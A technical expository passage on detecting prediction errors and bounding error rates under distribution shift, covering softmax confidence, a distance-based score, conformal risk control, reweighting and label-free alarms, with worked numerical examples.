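The transfer is plausibly good because disagreement between the probe and the model signals an error whatever the prompt is about, provided the probe can still recover the right answer. By contrast, a topic that was difficult for the model in one dataset may be absent from the next.

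The result is limited because the task is artificial and every answer is a single word that appears in the prompt. It's also unclear how the probe handled new action words, since the paper describes a probe that chooses from a fixed list. Without a shift, the entropy of the model's output was a stronger baseline than the model's confidence. The probe's advantage over entropy was only 0.025, which could be chance, and the tests on changed prompts don't include entropy.

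### Adding a distance score to softmax confidence

For image classifiers, softmax confidence is hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues compared many ways to detect failures in 2023. According to Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, those tests showed that no score based on a classifier's raw outputs consistently did better than softmax confidence. (The rescaling that fixed EfficientNet-V2-XL shows that such a score can help a particular network.)

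Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, keeps softmax confidence and adds a second score. It measures whether an image is unusual for the class the network has predicted:

1. Collect the network's internal features for the training images it classified correctly.
2. Remove the 512 directions in which those features vary most, since softmax confidence already captures most of what they show about the class.
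3. For a new image, measure the distance from what remains of its features to its 100th nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
4. Convert the distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images as the reference.
5. Combine the percentiles, *s* for softmax and *r* for the distance, as

score = *w* · ln *s* + (1 − *w*) · ln *r*

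Here *s* is the share of reference images with a lower softmax confidence, and *r* is the share with a larger distance. Shin and Kim choose the weight *w* that best separates right from wrong predictions on ordinary validation images. This weight is the only part of the method fitted to the network's errors.

For example, with a weight of 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, an image with *r* = 0.5 scores −0.69 and one with *r* = 0.01 scores −1.08. The second image ranks the same as one that has 0.34 on both measures. So a very unusual image scores somewhat lower, but the distance can't easily override softmax confidence.

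Shin and Kim tested five networks trained on ImageNet, each on 77 shifted test sets. Seventy-five sets contained artificially degraded images, such as blurred ones. Of the other two, one had photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers, and the other had artistic versions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings. The table gives average AUCs for three of the networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
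|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Best of nine scores based on internal features | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.811 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On the main measure, which compares the gate's error rates across all levels of coverage with those of a perfect ranking, CANARY was at least as good as softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests. Its AUC was at least as high in 379 tests, and the largest loss was 0.0002. Its average gains were also small, between 0.001 and 0.009 on these three networks.

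Both results partly reflect the weight given to softmax confidence, which ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. A score made up mostly of softmax confidence can't do much better or worse than softmax confidence alone. Kamath and colleagues' random forest had no such restriction. It could have learned to rely too much on passage length, for example, and then failed on a dataset where length had a different relationship to errors.

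A score that does well alone may also add little to softmax confidence. When Shin and Kim used a distance score alone, comparing each image only with training images in its predicted class, instead of with all training images, raised the AUC by an average of 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the score with softmax confidence, the improvement shrank to about 0.2 points, because the softmax probabilities already contained most of the extra information. Comparing within the class still mattered on the hard photographs, where comparing with all images could make the combined score worse than softmax alone.

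The gains were largest for the networks whose softmax confidence was weakest. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of training. Softmax confidence had an AUC of 0.878 on ordinary images for the first version and 0.865 for the second. On shifted images, CANARY added 0.08 percentage points for the first and 0.42 for the second. The results for gpt-oss-20b fit the same pattern, since its stated confidence already worked well enough that the probes could add little. A service can therefore roughly estimate how much a second model might add by checking how well its base model's confidence ranks errors.

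CANARY can't detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. If a photograph of a wolf produces the same features as a typical husky, it will be close to the training huskies, and softmax confidence in "husky" will also be high. Combining the two scores doesn't help here, because both are wrong for the same reason.

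## What each strategy can guarantee

No score catches every confident mistake, so a service may want a guarantee about how many get through. It could make three quite different promises:

1. Rising accuracy: selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises.
2. An error limit: the error rate on covered inputs stays below a set level.
3. A miss limit: the share of exceptions that the service fails to override stays below a set level.

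Doku's theorem is about whether accuracy rises, which requires condition C2 to hold on the new data as well as on the labelled cases used to check it. The theorem doesn't limit the error rate, since a gate can become more accurate at every step and still be wrong half the time.

Error limits and miss limits both cap the exceptions that get through, but an error limit caps them as a share of covered inputs, and a miss limit caps them as a share of all exceptions. In the earlier label-shift example, the detector missed half of all exceptions, but only 3.2% of unflagged predictions were exceptions, so it met a 5% error limit. After the shift, that share rose to 9.2%, which exceeded the limit. The detector still missed exactly half of all exceptions, so a miss limit that it met before the label shift still holds afterward.

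### Ten errors in 500

Suppose a gate accepts 500 held-out ratings and 10 of those predictions are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the sample may have been lucky. For any candidate true rate *p*, the chance of seeing a sample this good is

P(at most 10 errors) = sum over *k* from 0 to 10 of C(500, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(500 − *k*)

where C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 500 are wrong. At *p* = 2% this is about 58%, and at 3.4% it is about 5%. So 3.4% is a one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one sample in twenty would look this good.

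The calculation assumes that new ratings come from the same distribution as the 500, and that nobody used the 500 to train either model or to choose the threshold. It assumes nothing about the score, so a confidence gate and an exception detector get the same guarantee from the same labels. A poor score reduces coverage but doesn't invalidate the bound.

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) applied tests of this kind to both strategies. On ImageNet, they gated on the classifier's top probability, with an error limit of 15% and 5,000 labelled images for calibration. On a survey of household medical spending, they trained a second model to predict the size of the base model's residual and rejected cases where the predicted residual was large. They set a limit on the mean squared error of the remaining predictions, using 3,946 households for calibration. This limit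 would have been valid even if the second model had learned from misleading in-sample residuals.

### Trying many thresholds

A service usually wants the loosest threshold that meets its error limit, so it has to test several. Suppose it tests 20 whose true error rates are all just above the limit. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be up to 64%. In practice, the thresholds accept mostly the same cases, which lowers that figure, but the chance can still be well above 5%.

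The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each must pass at the 0.25% level, so 10 errors in 500 give an upper bound on the error rate of about 4.5% instead of 3.4%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found that another method was usually less conservative. The service orders the thresholds in advance, for example from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. It doesn't need to divide the 5% among the thresholds, because it can approve a bad one only if it approves the first bad one it tests, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

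The drawback is that the first test has to succeed. To establish a 5% error limit, the strictest threshold must accept at least 59 held-out cases, even if it makes no errors. Inversions can also stop the sequence too early. In the earlier three-band example, the top band alone had 20% errors and the top two bands together had 14.3%. With an 18% limit and plenty of data, the sequence would stop at the top band and never reach the threshold that accepts both bands, which meets the limit. So when C2 fails, the error limit still holds but the service may lose coverage. Starting at several points in the order, with the 5% significance level divided among them, makes this less likely.

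### A limit on missed exceptions

Lowering a detector's alarm level can only add flags, so the number of missed exceptions never rises. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use this property to set a threshold without correcting for the number tried. To apply their method to exceptions, take *n* held-out exceptions and choose the highest alarm level for which

(number missed + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

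With 99 exceptions and a 10% limit on misses, the detector may miss at most nine, because (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 10%. The 1 added to the nine misses counts the next exception as a miss, in case it is one. The guarantee holds because the next exception's score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores.

If 5% of ratings are exceptions, finding 99 of them takes about 2,000 labelled ratings. With fewer than nine exceptions, the only way to meet a 10% limit on missed exceptions is to flag everything.

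This limit holds on average over possible calibration samples, but it can be exceeded with any particular sample. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a large share of the splits must have exceeded 10%. A service that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold can instead use the binomial test on the exceptions, which allows it to miss at most four of the 99.

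The method can't be used directly to limit the error rate on covered inputs, because that rate can rise as a gate gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with this method, the error rate can then exceed the limit by almost any amount. The alternative in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* relies on stability, meaning that removing one calibration case hardly changes the outcome.

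Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, give average limits for accepted predictions directly, again for any score. One limits the total, counting accepted errors as a share of all inputs. The rule is to accept a new input if

(errors among held-out cases at least as confident + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

With 999 held-out cases and a 2% limit, the service accepts an input if at most 19 of the model's held-out errors have confidence at least as high as that input's. A second method limits the average loss per accepted prediction. Both limits held in tests on predicted lengths of stay in intensive care, where the score was the squared error predicted by a random forest.

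None of these guarantees applies to a single input. In the weekend and weekday example, the model's confidence was 0.8 for every viewing, but its error rate was 5% at weekends and 35% on weekdays. A gate with a 25% error limit could accept every prediction because the average error rate was 20%. Calibrating separately for each group would reveal the difference, but each group would need its own labels, and error rates may still vary within a group. A single viewing has only one outcome, so its error rate can't be measured.

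### A new mix of inputs

The reweighting that helps with retraining under covariate shift can also keep a limit valid, if the service applies it to the calibration cases. The weight is

*w*(*x*) = share of new inputs at *x* / share of old inputs at *x*

Suppose regular viewers supplied 400 of the 500 accepted ratings, with four errors, and occasional viewers supplied the other 100, with six errors. The gate accepts the same share of ratings from both groups. If the new inputs are half regular and half occasional, each regular viewer's rating gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each occasional viewer's gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted error rate is

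(4 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5) / (400 × 0.625 + 100 × 2.5) = 3.5%

compared with 2% before. The estimate is also less precise. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 500 weighted cases carry about as much information as 320 unweighted ones.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this kind of weighting for conformal prediction sets in 2019. "Conformal Risk Control," by Angelopoulos and colleagues, extends it to other losses that never increase as the rule gets stricter. If the weights are known, the limit is exact for any number of calibration cases. As with retraining, the old data must include every kind of input that appears in the new data.

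In practice, a service has to estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Bai and Jin prove only that their limits then hold in the long run, as the estimates approach the true weights. The limits held in their test on drug candidates with estimated weights, but the shift was gentle, since their formula for it can't make one molecule more than twice as over-represented as another. The limits also held in a simulation where weights differed by a factor of about six. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that larger weights need more calibration data and that capping them introduces bias. If labels accumulate and the service keeps choosing new thresholds, the method in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a limit that holds at every point in time, again assuming known weights.

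Rising accuracy has no such correction. Covariate shift can break C2, because C2 compares averages that depend on the mix of inputs. It can't break C1 if C1 holds for every input, since C1 compares inputs one at a time. In the earlier example with band accuracies of 0.50, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.95, selective accuracy rose at every step. If the top band becomes a fifth as common and the others stay equal in size, dropping the second band after the first lowers selective accuracy from 0.745 to 0.742.

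#### Adding a minimum coverage

A service can meet any error limit by rejecting nearly everything. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires a minimum coverage, and its procedure either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements or refuses. Certifying the error rate requires labelled old data, whereas certifying coverage requires only unlabelled new inputs. The number of labels needed grows as the required coverage approaches the maximum that the error limit allows, roughly quadrupling each time the gap halves.

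They also prove that if only a maximum is known for the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both, however much data it has. Intuitively, when there are endlessly many kinds of input, a finite sample contains hardly any kind twice, so it can't show whether the new inputs are concentrated on the kinds the model gets wrong. To address this, they divide inputs into a fixed number of groups in advance and assume that the weight is constant within each group.

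In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure certified a threshold in 583 when it was given the true weights and in only 8 when it had to estimate them. It violated neither guarantee in any setting. A method that treated its estimates as exact showed statistically significant violations in 662. On real data, when calibrated on SQuAD's Wikipedia questions and deployed on questions about news, the procedure certified no threshold because the estimated maximum coverage was below the required minimum.

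*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bounds selective risk and coverage together but does not claim that its guarantee holds when the distribution changes.

#### Rejecting where the old labels leave room for doubt

In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a different method, which needs unlabelled new inputs but no weights. It rejects new inputs on which rules that all fit the old labels disagree. It can limit errors under any covariate shift, but only if the correct label is a fixed function of the input, with no randomness, and that function belongs to a known, limited class. Star ratings are too noisy to meet these conditions. The method also guarantees no minimum coverage on the new data, so it may reject most of the new inputs. Liu and colleagues cite later work by Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade that makes this kind of learning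 computationally efficient.

### When the ratings themselves change

A small shift of any kind can raise the miss rate only slightly. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If old and new exceptions are 0.03 apart by this measure, a 10% miss limit becomes 13% at worst. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a looser bound that adds the distance once for every calibration case. When all those cases come from one distribution, adding it once is enough, because the threshold doesn't depend on the new case. But the distance includes changes in the ratings, which nobody can measure without new labels.

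Without labels or further assumptions, a large concept shift defeats both strategies. Suppose the base model predicts a 5 for every comedy, and every viewer has agreed so far. Next year there are two possibilities:

- Every viewer still gives comedies a 5, and every prediction is correct.
- Every viewer now gives comedies a 2, and every prediction is an exception.

The inputs are the same in both cases, so the confidence and detector scores are too. Any rule that accepts some comedies has an error rate of 0% in one case and 100% in the other. The service can guarantee an error limit below 100% only by rejecting every comedy, even if nothing has changed, and it can guarantee that it misses no exceptions only by flagging every comedy.

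New labels solve this problem for either strategy. If the service labels 500 accepted cases drawn at random from the new data and finds 10 errors, the 3.4% bound applies again, whatever kind of shift took place, until the distribution changes again.

Labels can help a gate meet its error limit again without restoring its coverage. In the earlier example where more people start watching alone, no threshold that accepts any inputs meets a 25% error limit after the change. Accepting only comedies gives 60% errors, and accepting everything gives 40%. The service can keep its limit only by sending every input to the fallback, even though the documentaries alone, with 20% errors, would meet it.

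#### Adjusting after every rating

If labels keep arriving, the service can adjust its threshold continually. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed this method, called adaptive conformal inference, for prediction sets in 2021. A version for a gate starts with a threshold of 0.5 and a target of 5%. Whenever the service uses a prediction that turns out to be an exception, it raises the threshold by 0.0095. After any other input, it lowers the threshold by 0.0005.

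Confidence scores never exceed 1, so once the threshold passes 1 the gate accepts nothing and the errors stop. The threshold therefore never gets above 1.01. After *T* inputs with *m* used exceptions, it equals 0.5 + 0.01 · (*m* − 0.05*T*), and so

*m*/*T* ≤ 0.05 + 51/*T*

After 10,000 inputs, at most about 5.5% of them are used exceptions, even if viewers' tastes have flipped repeatedly. The same updates work if the score is one minus a detector's predicted risk.

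This guarantee applies over the long run, so the service may still make many errors in a row just after a change. It may also meet the guarantee by accepting almost no predictions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) makes a similar point about prediction intervals, which can keep their coverage under shift by becoming too wide to be useful. The service also needs a rating for every prediction it uses. If it ranks a film last because of a wrong prediction, few people will watch the film, and the service may never discover the error.

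### Alarms without labels

If new labels are slow to arrive, an error predictor can at least warn that something may have gone wrong. Amoukou and colleagues designed an alarm that flags inputs with a high predicted error and tracks how many it flags. They use old labelled data to choose two cutoffs, one for what counts as a large error and one for the predicted error that triggers a flag. They pick the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

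The reasoning behind the alarm is short. The new rate of large errors is at least the share of inputs correctly flagged, which is the flagged share minus the rate of false flags. The new rate of false flags is unknown, so the method uses the old one:

new rate of large errors ≥ new flagged share − old rate of false flags

This step assumes that false flags haven't become more common. The alarm sounds when the right-hand side, minus a margin for sampling error, exceeds the old rate of large errors. The margin is valid at all times, so the service can check after every input.

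For example, suppose 10% of old inputs had large errors, and the predictor correctly flagged half of those and wrongly flagged another 1% of all inputs. Large errors then rise to 18%. The predictor still catches half, and false flags stay at 1%, so the flagged share rises from 6% to 10%. The formula gives 9%, which is below the old 10% rate of large errors, so the alarm does not sound. Amoukou and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, which compares the 9% with the old rate of correct flags, 5%, and does sound the alarm. Its guarantee against false alarms concerns large errors that the predictor can catch, which may become more common even if large errors overall do not.

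In their experiments, the assumption about false flags held about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point. They also trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from single US states and tested them on data from other states and later years. The alarm caught 48% of the harmful shifts (those that made errors more common), and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. On a health survey, it caught 74% of harmful shifts, and 4% of its alarms were false. A rival method, Detectron, caught 98% of the harmful shifts in that survey, but 60% of its alarms were false.

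The assumption protects against false alarms but doesn't ensure that the alarm sounds when it should. In the example where more people watch alone, an old error predictor flags documentaries. After the change, it flags just as many documentaries and just as many of those flags are false, so the assumption holds. Because the flags haven't increased, the alarm doesn't sound, even though exceptions have risen from 15% to 40% of ratings. A method that Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas published in 2022 needs labels, but it would catch this change because it tracks the actual errors and requires no assumptions about the type of shift.

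The table sets out what each method promises and what that promise depends on.

| Strategy | Promise | Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that satisfies C2 | Selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises | C2 also holds on the new data | A new mix of inputs or changed tastes that create an inversion |
| Gate or detector, threshold tested on held-out labels | With 95% confidence, the error rate on covered inputs is below the limit | New inputs and outcomes resemble the held-out ones | Any shift that makes errors more common among accepted inputs, or trying many thresholds without a correction |
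| Gate or detector, calibrated on held-out exceptions | On average, the share of exceptions missed is below the limit | New exceptions resemble the held-out ones | New kinds of exception, but not a rise in the number of the old kind |
| Gate or detector, calibrated with weights | The chosen limit still holds after covariate shift | Known weights, and old data that include every kind of new input | Wrong weights or concept shift |
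| Gate or detector, adjusted after every label | In the long run, used exceptions are at most a set share of all inputs | A label arrives for every prediction used | Missing labels |
| Rejection where rules that fit the old labels disagree | Few errors among accepted inputs after any covariate shift | A fixed labelling rule without noise, from a known class | Noisy labels or concept shift |
| Alarm based on an error predictor | False alarms are rare | False flags do not become more common | More flags on accurate predictions; concept shift can also go unnoticed |
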